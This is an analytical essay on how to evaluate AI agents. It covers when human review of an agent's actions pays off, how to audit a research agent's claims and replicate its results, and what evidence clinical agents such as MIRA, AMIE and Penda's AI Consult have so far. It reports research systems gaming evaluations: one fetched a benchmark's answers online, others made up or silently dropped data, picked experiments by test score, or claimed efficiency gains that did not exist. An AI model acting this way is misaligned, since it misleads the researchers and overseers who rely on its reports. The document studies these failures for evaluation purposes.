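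Whether an approval step is worth having then depends mostly on how many errors the reviewers catch. It pays for itself if

*c* × *e* × *h* > *k*,

where *k* is the cost of one review and the other letters mean what they did in the formula for expected harm: *c* is the share of errors caught, *e* the share of actions that are wrong, and *h* the harm from each. Suppose that 1% of the airline's charges are wrong, each wrong charge costs it $150, and a 30-second review costs 33 cents in wages. Reviewers then have to catch at least 22% of the errors. At 60%, as in the simulated day, the step is clearly worthwhile. At 13.6% it costs more than it saves, and the airline should improve the review, let the charges through without one, or take the permission away.

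The airline can estimate *c* by planting errors. Two an hour over a 40-hour week makes 80, and if the reviewers catch half of them, the estimate is accurate to within about 11 percentage points.

For rare disasters, the same calculation usually favours withholding the permission. In the earlier example of a $10 million disaster that strikes once in 100,000 actions, the expected loss was $100 per action. Reviewers who catch 60% of disasters reduce that to $40, so each action must be worth more than $40 plus the cost of the review, and most bookings are not worth that much. A reviewer who reliably spots a planted baggage error may also still miss the one request in 100,000 that is unlike any seen before.

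## What a research assistant's result proves

An agent that only searches the literature, writes code and analyses data has few permissions to remove. If the harness keeps it in a sandbox, it can't charge a card or mix a chemical, and its mistakes do harm only when somebody believes them, for example if a laboratory spends a year on a false lead. The people who rely on such an agent usually see only a number or a finished paper, and they have to judge how much research supports it.

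### Correct numbers with little behind them

An agent can get a number right without doing the research it describes. In the fieldwork on fruit flies, an agent produced an acceptable average from a single fly. Queen and colleagues had to drop Kosmos, a commercial research system, from a comparison of how well systems predict the effects of mutations because it had fetched the benchmark's answers from the internet.

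*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports a search for subtler faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a project from an idea to a written paper. The researchers invented a puzzle that could not have been in either system's training data, in which a program must sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They set up a separate experiment for each suspected fault.

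Neither system trained on the test data, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either chose flattering metrics on purpose. But when asked to choose four of 20 datasets, the systems tended to pick those on which earlier methods had scored well, or the first few on the list. Both systems sometimes made up their own data or used only part of the data they had, without disclosing this in the paper. Most seriously, the component that selects which experiments to report could see the test scores, and it favoured experiments that did well on the test even when their training or validation results were weak.

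Suppose an agent tries 20 equally good methods, each right 70% of the time, on a test with 1,000 items and reports the best score. Chance moves each score by about 1.4 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will average about 72.7% if their errors are unrelated. Rerunning the winning program on the same test will reproduce its score, even though that score is about 2.7 points too high. Even a careful reader of the paper would miss the problem without a test on fresh data or a log of the other 19 attempts.

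### A paper that looks finished

Peer review, the usual check on a whole paper, is unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* cites two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of getting in, submitting ten gives a 65% chance of at least one acceptance.

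The evaluators behind the case studies therefore used better-informed judges. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, then asked the original authors to review the agents' papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, computing time for experiments and web access. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

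The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small datasets they had generated or assembled by hand, and presented the weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers criticised the drafts over dozens of rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

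Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an agent had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, failed in nearly all the same ways. Stronger models have come out since.

The finished manuscripts were good evidence that the agents could build and run experiments, but not that the experiments answered the question. Most of the faults were visible in the papers themselves, so the case studies support expert review more than log reading. The logs helped explain the faults, for example by showing that both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

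### Checking a report claim by claim

Few readers have spent months on the question a report answers, so they need a cheaper way to check it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose a standard they call claim-level auditability. A research agent meets it only if independent reviewers can check its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them:

*E*(verify) ≪ *E*(generate).

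The reviewers may use the report, the cited sources and a provenance graph, which links each claim back through the agent's reasoning to particular passages in the sources. If they have to rerun experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from logs, the agent fails.

To illustrate the problem, Rasheed and colleagues describe an evaluation in which The AI Scientist had to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but used 23% more computation, yet its paper claimed better training efficiency. The evaluators needed hours with the code and logs to work out what had happened, almost as long as they would have needed to do the research themselves.

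Two of the proposed measures are fractions. Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace back to a source. Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim, counting each pairing of a claim with a source as one citation.

Suppose an agent writes a report with ten claims about whether text reminders help patients take their blood-pressure tablets.

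| Claims | Can a reader trace them? | Citations | Citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| 6 and 7 | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| 8 to 10 | No source given | 0 | 0 |

Coverage = 7/10 = 0.70

Soundness = 9/12 = 0.75

Claim 6 might cite a real trial that tested phone calls instead of texts. Only five of the ten claims have a source that supports them, even though both scores look fairly good. The agent could raise its soundness to 9/10 by deleting the citations for claims 6 and 7, but its coverage would fall to 0.5. Readers therefore need both figures, and preferably the number of claims that pass both tests. Neither measure weights claims by importance, so an agent can improve its scores by adding trivial claims with good sources.

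A third measure, contradiction transparency, is the share of conflicts between the retrieved sources that the report discloses. If there are two conflicts between retrieved trials and the report mentions one, it scores 0.5. A trial that the agent never retrieved doesn't affect the score, even if it contradicts the report. The fourth measure, audit effort, is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

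Agents can now write a report in minutes, and the effort condition becomes harder to meet as they get faster, even if checking takes no longer than before. It would be better to compare the effort of checking with the effort a person would need to do the research, as Rasheed and colleagues do for The AI Scientist.

They argue that logs can't replace the graph, and most logs do lack its links between evidence and conclusions. But if the agent draws the graph, a link marked "supports" is just more text the model produced. Soundness is the more informative score because a reviewer can compare a claim with the cited passage. The reviewer has no outside source for checking the reasoning steps in between.

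### Running the research again without its history

Evaluators can also learn about the process without reading the log, by rerunning the agent under different conditions. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a three-gate procedure called the Discovery Certification Protocol. The claimant registers the model, budget, starting information and scoring rules before the run.

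Gate 1 tests whether the result is valid and useful. The agent commits to its final output before an evaluator scores it on sealed data. The output must follow the rules and beat a baseline by a margin fixed in advance.

Gate 2 tests whether fresh agents can reach the same result without the experiments. They get the same model, tools, budget and starting data, along with every web page the original agent saw, but not its history or any new measurements. The claim fails if even one fresh agent comes within a small tolerance of the original score by any valid method. If none of 96 agents does, the calculation behind the 3/*p* rule, at 99% confidence instead of 95%, gives an upper bound of 4.7% on the chance that another would succeed, just under the protocol's usual limit of 5%. If fresh agents find a route once in 100 attempts on average, 96 attempts would still miss it 38% of the time.

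Gate 3, which is optional, tests whether feedback from experiments helped. Pairs of agents continue from the same saved point in the run, with one agent getting the true results of its experiments and the other getting uninformative messages. Passing requires the true results to improve the outcome by more than a set margin. A separate check compares two kinds of uninformative message on problems that need no experiments, to make sure the choice of message doesn't itself affect the agents.

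Ning and colleagues tried the protocol mainly on small problems with agents built on DeepSeek's models. The table's last column gives how many agents out of 30 reached the target with true results and with uninformative messages.

| Task | Original score | Score that counts as a match | Best fresh agent | Gate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a database | 0.886 | 0.881 | 0.673 | Pass (30 and 0) |
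| Simulated catalyst recipe | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.815 | Pass (30 and 0) |
| Yacht data | 0.768 | 0.718 | 0.464 | Inconclusive (9 and 0) |
| Radar data (Ionosphere) | 0.655 | 0.605 | 0.417 | Inconclusive (16 and 0) |
| Packing problem (knapsack) | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.936 | Not run |

The packing problem failed Gate 2 because a fresh agent did slightly better than the original. The original solution is still valid and beats the baseline. The failure refutes only the claim that the original agent needed its experiments to find that solution. This matters for judging the agent as a researcher, but hardly at all for using the solution.

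The yacht and radar tasks use real data. Four on-off choices give 16 ways to process each dataset. The agent starts with the results for two of them, may measure eight more, and must predict the other six. Its score depends on how well the completed table of results shows the effect of each choice. The evaluator copies the eight measurements into the table automatically, so the original agent had a large advantage over fresh agents that knew only two results. On the radar data, copying in those measurements and filling the gaps with an average scores 0.426, which is higher than any of the 96 fresh agents scored. The task's design therefore made Gate 2 easier for the original agent to pass.

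Gate 3 was harder to pass. The protocol required a lower bound of at least 0.30 on the difference that true results made, but the 99% intervals ran from −0.08 to 0.57 for the yacht data and from 0.09 to 0.78 for the radar data. One of the checks also failed on each dataset. Even with true results, only 9 of 30 new runs matched the original yacht score, so the first agent had been somewhat lucky.

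Ning and colleagues ran all of these audits themselves, and no independent authority has issued a certificate. A pass applies only to one model and budget, since a stronger model might reach the same result by reasoning alone. The database audit took 504 model sessions and cost only about $61, but a project that trains large models for a week could hardly afford 96 repeats.

The protocol shows that evaluators can use outcome tests to answer some questions about process. Gate 3, like the experiment with forced membership lookups, tests whether a step made a difference, which evaluators can't determine from a log alone.

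### What auditors find with good records

Queen and colleagues tested how much an auditor's success depends on the records it gets. They used reports on classifying variable stars, whose brightness changes over time, from Kosmos, a general coding agent and their own DiscoveryAgent. They took 50 claims from each system's reports and altered 25 to make the research look better, for example by raising a score, enlarging a sample or removing a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections. An auditing agent then had to find the altered claims.

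GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 as the auditor when it could search DiscoveryAgent's records, or about two mistakes per 50 claims. Scores were lower with the other two systems' records, and using smaller auditing models reduced scores more on those records than on DiscoveryAgent's. With only the reports, F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. An auditor that flagged every claim would have scored 0.667, so auditors without records must have missed most of the alterations.

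The auditors usually missed errors because the evidence was scattered. One altered Kosmos report claimed that 58.7% of the stars had data in one colour band, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors caught this, because the summary they opened only referred to another file. Five of nine noticed that the rate of confusion between two rare classes had been changed from 43% to 34%. The correct value was in a notebook's output, not in the main results table.

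Queen and colleagues tested their own system, DiscoveryAgent, with records they had designed for this kind of search. Some sets of altered claims may also have been easier than others. The researchers had language models rate the difficulty of each claim without information about which system it came from, and DiscoveryAgent kept its lead after they adjusted for the ratings. An outside team should still repeat the test.

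In a small trial, they also gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to find errors in a paper that contained 36 planted ones. Four had the paper and the code, and found 0.25 planted errors each on average. The other four also had the full records and an auditing agent to question, and found 3.5 each. But the code-only group was not allowed to use any AI tools, so the trial can't separate the value of the records from the value of having an AI assistant. Even the better-equipped reviewers missed about 90% of the planted errors.

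Both tests measure whether a report matches its record, which it can do perfectly even when the analysis is bad. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had to identify families of related genes. It grouped them by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" became one family. A later audit caught this, but only because someone knew that shared first letters don't show that genes are related.

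Luo and colleagues had earlier tested whether a language model could detect flaws in research methods. The model was 51% accurate when it read only the finished papers, about as good as chance if half the cases were flawed, and 74% accurate when it also had the logs and code. They recommend that journals require logs and code for research done by AI systems. The gain is large enough to justify this, though such an auditor would still be wrong about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better.

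### Results that need little history

If a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof, a reader needs to know almost nothing about where the proof came from, because the software checks every step against fixed rules. Those rules are the same whether an agent found the proof after 10,000 failures or a professor wrote it. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed result and contains no extra assumptions, but doesn't need a log of the agent's work to do so.

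Other results are also much easier to check than to find. Anyone can add up the weights in a packing solution, or run the database queries and count the work saved. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* mentions agents that reportedly beat a human record for training a small language model quickly, and another laboratory can check this by timing the same program. These claims satisfy the effort condition without any provenance, so Rasheed and colleagues' objection to rerunning experiments seems too strict for computational work. Claims about how a program will perform on new cases also need fresh test data, as the 72.7% example shows.

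Figures calculated from public data come close to this standard. DiscoveryAgent reported that the median home-insurance premium in Florida rose from $1,400 in 2018 to $2,200 in 2023, and anyone can recalculate both figures from the census files. Explanations are harder to check. The economist who worked with the agent had to keep steering it away from causal claims that the data couldn't support.

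Independent replication can make up for not knowing how a result was produced, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one in ten of the effects an agent looks for is real. A test detects a real effect 80% of the time and, when there is no effect, gives a false positive 5% of the time. One agent runs a single planned analysis. Another runs 20 separate analyses, reports one that detected an effect and hides the rest. In each replication, other researchers collect new data and run one analysis chosen in advance.

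| Chance that the effect is real | One planned analysis | One success from 20 hidden attempts |
|---|---|---|
| After the agent's result | 64% | 15% |
| After one successful replication | 97% | 73% |
| After two | 99.8% | 98% |

A log of the hidden attempts is very valuable before anyone has repeated the work, but it adds very little after two replications. It can help a laboratory decide which results are worth repeating.

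The replications have to be independent. Two copies of the same model analysing the same data may make the same mistake, and Miao and colleagues found that agents' conclusions can follow the persona they were given. Queen and colleagues used auditing agents to repeat several of DiscoveryAgent's genetic analyses. The same team did this on largely the same data, so it was a reanalysis rather than a replication. It was still useful, because one apparent link between a class of genes and suitability as drug targets weakened once the team allowed for how thoroughly scientists had studied each gene.

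Biological claims usually need more evidence than computation alone. *Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls for separate evidence of technical performance, biological discovery, experimental validation and clinical benefit. An agent that analyses tumour data correctly has shown only technical performance.

For some claims, the history of the work is most of the evidence. When an agent reports that it tried an idea and the idea failed, a reader needs to know how hard it tried, because the rejected papers show that an agent can make very little effort. When an agent reports that a literature search found no trials of a drug combination, one overlooked trial would disprove the claim, so a reader can't have any confidence in it without knowing which databases the agent searched, which terms it used and which papers it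 excluded.

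## What clinical agents must show before they act on patients

An agent that can order drugs can harm a patient directly, unlike a research assistant. Developers and hospitals therefore test clinical agents in stages, starting far from any patient. Ahn advises judging each study by how close it comes to an action that affects a patient.

| Kind of study | Who the agent works on | What the study can't show |
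|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Invented patients or actors | How the agent copes with real patients and messy records |
| Retrospective test | Past patients, through their records | What would have happened if doctors had done as the agent proposed |
| Silent prospective trial | Current patients, with the output hidden from staff | How clinicians respond to the output |
| Supervised use | Current patients, with a clinician deciding | Whether the patients would have done as well without it |
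| Randomized trial | Current patients, with chance deciding whose care involves the agent | Harms too rare or too slow to appear during the trial |

A randomized study can still be far removed from patient care. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed real but de-identified cases from a clinic for inherited heart disease. Help from AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, was randomly assigned. Subspecialists then judged the assessments without knowing which cardiologists had had help. This is a good way to find out whether AMIE improves cardiologists' assessments, but no patient's treatment depended on them.

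### Where most clinical agents stand

*AI agents in clinical practice*, the evidence map from July 2026, uses a coarser scale with four tiers:

- E0: no peer-reviewed evaluation.
- E1: early evaluation by observation or simulation, including feasibility studies that don't measure effects on patients. The study must name the task, setting and comparator, and report at least one measure of process.
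- E2: a prospective study in a working clinic, without randomization but with a comparator, that measures effects on process or intermediate outcomes.
- E3: a randomized or quasi-experimental trial with outcomes that matter to patients.

E1 is broad enough to include both a test on invented cases and a silent trial on current patients, although a hospital learns far more from the silent trial.

In the map's table, 20 of the 29 agents are at E0 and the other nine are at E1. Some of the E1 grades look generous, since Oracle's note-taking agent and Salesforce's agent for follow-up calls received them based on vendor or press claims. The map's search ended in October 2025, so it doesn't include studies from 2026.

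Many of the E0 agents handle billing, scheduling or transcription, which mostly belong in the lowest of the R0 to R3 risk tiers, so their lack of evidence is less alarming. But some already act at scale. Cohere Health's agent decides on prior authorization, the approval that American insurers often require before a treatment. The company claims to process more than 12 million requests a year and to approve 90% of them automatically, figures that need an independent audit, according to the map. A transcription agent can also move out of the lowest tier without any change to its model if a hospital connects its notes to a system that places medication orders.

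### What the steps add to a score

Ahn describes two earlier studies that measured more than final answers. Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested, so the error rates are out of date, but the methods are still useful.

Dyke Ferber and colleagues tested an oncology agent in 2025 on 20 fictional patients with gastrointestinal cancers. They divided its answers into 245 parts and judged 223 of them (91%) correct and six potentially harmful. The agent made 56 of the 64 tool calls that the cases required, and 194 of its 257 citations (75%) matched what it had written.

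Six harmful parts in 245 is only 2.4%, but each patient received about 12 parts. If the harmful ones fell at random, the chance that a patient received at least one would be

1 − (239/245)^12.25 ≈ 0.26.

They may instead have clustered in one or two patients. A hospital needs the rate per patient, which here could be from 5% to 30%.

A doctor who supervises the agent by checking its sources will find that about one citation in four doesn't fit, even though 91% of the advice is correct. The doctor may then reject good advice or, more likely, stop checking the sources.

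In the other study, Goodell and colleagues tested agents on clinical calculations. Dedicated calculators cut the share of wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models, and from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA. Document retrieval or a general code interpreter alone helped less. Counting wrong answers was enough to show that the calculators worked, but examining the agents' steps is useful for the remaining 4.8%, because choosing the wrong calculator and entering the wrong number need different fixes.

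The calculators must also be correct. AgentMD, another system that Ahn describes, builds its own risk calculators from published papers, and its computing logic was correct 87.6% of the time. A calculator with faulty logic will keep giving patients wrong scores, even if the agent enters their data carefully.

### MIRA and 574 past patients

Ferber's group has since built MIRA, an agent that does much more. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports a test of MIRA in a simulated hospital record system, using the cases of 574 people whom a Boston hospital had treated between 2008 and 2019 for one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. A second language model played each patient, using the history in the record. MIRA questioned the patient, ordered tests, made a diagnosis, prescribed drugs, scheduled operations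 and arranged admission.

Ferber and colleagues compared MIRA with two groups of doctors, who used the same interface, on 311 of the cases. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of them correctly. Four board-certified physicians scored 78.1%, and a mixed group of six, mostly doctors still in training, scored 71.1%.

The interface may account for some of that gap. A hospital doctor can usually order a standard panel of blood tests with one click, but the researchers left panels out to make the task harder, so the doctors and MIRA had to pick individual tests from a list of 246. The board-certified doctors requested 28% of the blood tests in the original records, and MIRA requested 51%. Picking tests one at a time is tedious for a person but takes a program almost no time, so the doctors may have made some of their wrong diagnoses because they lacked results they would normally have had.

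The choice of patients also made the task simpler than work in an emergency department. Ferber and colleagues wanted cases that a doctor could solve with the first day's results, so they kept only patients whose admission and discharge diagnoses matched. That is reasonable for scoring, but it excludes the patients whom the hospital first misdiagnosed, and an agent could greatly help or harm those patients.

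A board-certified physician reviewed MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no severe drug interactions, allergy conflicts, unsafe opioid prescriptions or doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys. By the 3/*p* rule, the true rate of each kind of error could still be as high as about 5%. The published counts imply that, of these patients' 468 prescriptions, 11 had the wrong numerical dose and 15 had the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. This is consistent with the physician's findings because a wrong dose doesn't necessarily trigger any of the safety checks. A pharmacist would probably catch many of these errors, but an agent that submits its own orders would need another safeguard.

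A separate test used 80 constructed cases to check whether MIRA admitted the right patients. It admitted all 38 who needed a hospital bed but also, according to the published rates, nine of the 42 who could have gone home. Erring toward admission is sensible, but a full hospital could not handle that many unnecessary admissions for long.

MIRA's accuracy fell under all six alterations that Ferber and colleagues made to the simulated patients, which included making them anxious and having them speak only German. Their description of its accuracy as stable is therefore too strong. Changing the patient's sex lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 2.5 to 17.5). That drop was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests, but 80 cases are too few to show that it isn't real.

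Past records also can't show whether an agent's choice would have been better than the doctors', however the patients are chosen. Ferber and colleagues scored MIRA's choice of operations by whether the Boston doctors had chosen the same ones. An agent that made a better choice would lose marks, because nobody can find out how the patient would have fared with that choice.

### AMIE and patient actors

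Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), who developed AMIE, used actors instead in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in Nature on the same day. They wrote 100 scenarios, each with three visits. The actors held text chats with AMIE and with one of 21 primary care doctors, in random order. Specialists then rated the management plans without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor had written them.

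| Share of cases rated favourably | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate, visit 1 | 95% | 72% |
| Overall plan appropriate, visit 3 | 98% | 81% |
| Treatment precise enough, visit 1 | 96% | 62% |
| Free of significant errors, visit 3 | 98% | 89% |

The doctors were at some disadvantage too. They worked in Canada and India, but the scenarios followed British guidelines, which they could look up. They also wrote their plans as free text, whereas the ordering software in a clinic requires a dose and a duration. But the visits were only a day or two apart, so the doctors could remember the cases more easily than they would real ones.

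AMIE did much worse on a separate set of multiple-choice questions about medicines. With drug references available, it answered 73.8% of the easier questions correctly and 57.9% of the harder ones. The doctors scored 67.4% and 47.8%. These figures suggest that a specialist can judge a plan good overall even when the knowledge of drugs behind it is patchy. They don't predict prescribing errors, because the question writers had selected for difficulty. Liévin and colleagues also warn of hidden errors in AMIE's written reasoning, which they did not count. They say the system isn't ready for clinical care.

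Since both studies used simulated encounters, MIRA and AMIE would remain at E1 on the evidence map's scale.

### Testing on current patients without affecting them

A silent trial is harder to run with an agent than with a program that only predicts. A sepsis predictor produces a risk score, and researchers wait to see who develops sepsis. An agent might order a CT scan, but in a silent trial nobody sees the order, so the scan never happens and the agent has no result to use in its next step. After a few such differences, the case the agent is managing no longer matches the real patient's. Researchers can partly solve this by restarting the agent from the real record at every decision, but then they learn only about single decisions, not how errors build up over an admission.

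Silent trials remove the selection problem if they include every patient who arrives. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) calls for representative, consecutive patients for this reason, along with testing at outside institutions and surveillance after deployment. Few developers have reached this stage. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States and concluded that clinical agents there work under near-total human oversight. They also cite an analysis in which 83% of agent evaluations measured technical correctness and only 5% followed the system's behaviour over time.

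### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from live care concerns a system that can't act. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. The clinician decides what to do. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda first tried reminders based on fixed decision trees, but these couldn't cover the variety of patients its clinicians see. It then tried a first version with a language model, which it redesigned partly to avoid tiring clinicians with alerts.

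OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes the first large study, which covered 39,849 visits. It reports that clinicians with the copilot made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI was a partner in the study and supplied the model, so it had an interest in the result.

Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that two patients died whose deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts. In one case, the clinician ignored several red alerts. Early in the study, clinicians ignored more than 35% of critical warnings, and Penda's managers had to track ignored alerts and coach staff. Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes.

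Sofi also reports that the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Some of the reduction in errors may come from this extra time with each patient, which a clinic could arrange without AI. At these visit lengths, a clinician who saw patients back to back for eight hours would see about 29 with the tool instead of 37. Where clinicians are scarce, this means some patients wait longer or go home unseen, an effect that a study of completed visits does not measure.

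A randomized trial followed in 2025 and was published in Nature Medicine in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In 16 clinics, 103 clinical officers, who practise with a three-year diploma, treated 9,691 patients. The trial randomly assigned officers to use either AI Consult or only the ordinary electronic record. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

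The tool cost four cents per patient, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Six Kenyan family physicians graded the officers' notes and found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the group with AI. Treatment failures, which included deaths and unresolved symptoms, were reportedly 23% lower in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe and says it improved decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes.

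Data from 14 days and roughly 4,800 patients in the AI group support only a limited claim of safety. A serious harm that never occurred among those patients could still affect up to about 1 in 1,600. The better grades also need some caution, because physicians graded the same notes that AI Consult checks for gaps. An officer who adds a missing sentence after a yellow alert may earn a better grade for the same care.

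This trial is the only one of these studies that could count as E3, but it tested AI Consult as an adviser, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI Consult could change a prescription itself. Clinicians could then no longer prevent a change by ignoring a red alert, whether the alert was correct or wrong.

### Why outcomes need so many patients

Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would take about 139,000 people. This difficulty predates AI. In 1966, the physician Avedis Donabedian distinguished the structure of care (such as staff and equipment), its process (what clinicians do) and its outcome (what happens to the patient). For an agent, permissions and the harness are structure, and the log records much of the process.

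In the BMJ in 1995, Mant and Hicks compared how many heart-attack patients it would take to reveal a difference in care between hospitals. Process measures needed far fewer patients than death rates did. The standard formula for comparing two proportions shows why. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

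patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug is known to cut deaths after a heart attack from 12% to 9%. One hospital gives it to 90% of its patients and another to 60%. An auditor who counts prescriptions needs about 29 patients from each hospital to detect the difference. The death rates would be 9.3% and 10.2%, and detecting that difference takes about 17,000 patients from each.

The same formula helps interpret the Kenyan figures. If 2% of patients normally have a treatment failure (an assumed rate) and AI Consult cut this by a tenth, to 1.8%, a trial would need about 146,000 patients in total to detect the difference, close to Mateen's estimate of 139,000. To detect a 23% cut, it would need only about 26,000, or somewhat more because patients of the same officer tend to resemble one another. Mateen's estimate therefore seems to be based on a smaller benefit than the reported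 23%, which is another reason not to rely on that percentage.

As with the skipped dose checks described earlier, a clinic can count missed kidney tests within weeks but might wait years to see enough kidney failures for a comparison.

### Better measurements and more deaths

In the example with two hospitals, counting prescriptions worked because earlier trials had already shown that the drug saved lives. Without that knowledge, a process measure can count the wrong treatment as good care. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs such as encainide and flecainide to heart-attack survivors with irregular extra heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the extra beats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died over about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

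Some drugs that made patients' heartbeats regular also increased deaths. An auditor who checked only whether doctors prescribed the drugs, or whether heartbeats became regular, would have given the best marks to the care that killed more people. Similarly, in 2008 the ACCORD diabetes trial stopped its intensive treatment early because more patients receiving it had died, even though it had brought their blood sugar closer to normal.

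*AI agents in clinical practice* argues that in clinical reasoning and communication with patients "the process is the outcome". This is true of some things a patient is entitled to, such as an honest explanation of an operation's risks, but not of drug treatment, where a well-reasoned decision can still shorten the patient's life.

The results for MIRA and AMIE depend heavily on agreement with guidelines. On average, MIRA followed them 35 percentage points more often than the board-certified physicians did. Some guideline recommendations rest on large trials and others on expert opinion, so a hospital should ask for a separate score for each kind. MIRA was also more likely than the doctors to prescribe intravenous fluids for pancreatitis, which counts in its favour, but evaluators need to check how much fluid it ordered and how fast it was to be given. A trial published in 2022 found that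 giving these patients a lot of fluid quickly caused fluid overload without helping them.

A hospital can therefore accept process measures in place of outcomes for steps that trials have linked to patients' health. The hospital still needs outcome data for a new kind of decision, or for an agent that combines familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. Since a trial the size of Penda's could miss a worthwhile benefit, it could also miss a harm of the same size.

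### Letting an agent renew prescriptions in stages

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot with the company Doctronic in which an AI system renews long-term prescriptions. Under the terms announced at its launch, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system renewed drugs in that class without their review.

If the doctors find no errors in 250 renewals for one drug class, the 3/*p* rule puts the error rate for that class below about 1.2%, or 2.4% if they notice only half of the errors. The family practice in the earlier example needed 0.4%, which takes about 750 renewals without an error. Pooling ten drug classes would give 2,500 renewals and a limit of 0.12%, but that limit would apply only to the average across the classes.

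Requiring a fixed number of reviewed renewals also treats all drugs alike. An error rate of 1.2% might be tolerable for an antihistamine but unacceptable for a blood thinner, where a wrong dose can cause a fatal bleed. It would make more sense to base the number on the harm a wrong renewal could do.

A comparison between an agent and ordinary prescription renewal should cover delays as well as errors, because patients run out of tablets while they wait for a doctor. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, want evaluators of clinical agents to measure time to action as well as safety and patient outcomes. For renewals, evaluators would count the days patients go without their medicine, both when the agent is used and when it isn't.

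A system's behaviour can change quickly after its review. *AI agents in clinical practice* gives the example of a sepsis predictor from the records company Epic. Across 24 hospitals, its alerts rose by 43% within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. A renewal agent could drift in the same way after a drug shortage or a new guideline, so the operator needs a rule for withdrawing permission as well as granting it. For example, the harness could go back to requiring a doctor's approval for a drug class whenever the share of requests the agent refuses moves outside its usual range.

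American law makes a distinction close to the one between advising and acting. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. To be excluded, the software must support a health professional and let them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. It also can't analyse medical images or signals. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA said it would not enforce its device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

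A renewal agent that suggests renewals and shows its sources could fit this exemption, but one that issues them on its own could not, because no professional reviews the recommendation first. The exemption also assumes that professionals who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so. The clinicians in Nairobi who ignored red alerts show that this isn't safe to assume. Regulating an agent as a device doesn't guarantee a trial either. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues note that many AI devices reach the American market by routes that require no prospective clinical evaluation, and that recalls are concentrated among products without clinical validation.

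A staged pilot could produce randomized trial evidence at little extra cost. A state or hospital network that plans to expand an agent's permissions clinic by clinic can randomize the order in which clinics start. It can then compare rates of wrong doses, days without medicine and hospital admissions between clinics that have started and those still waiting. If the most enthusiastic clinics go first, it won't know whether a difference comes from the agent or from the clinics.

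## What laboratory agents must show before they run experiments

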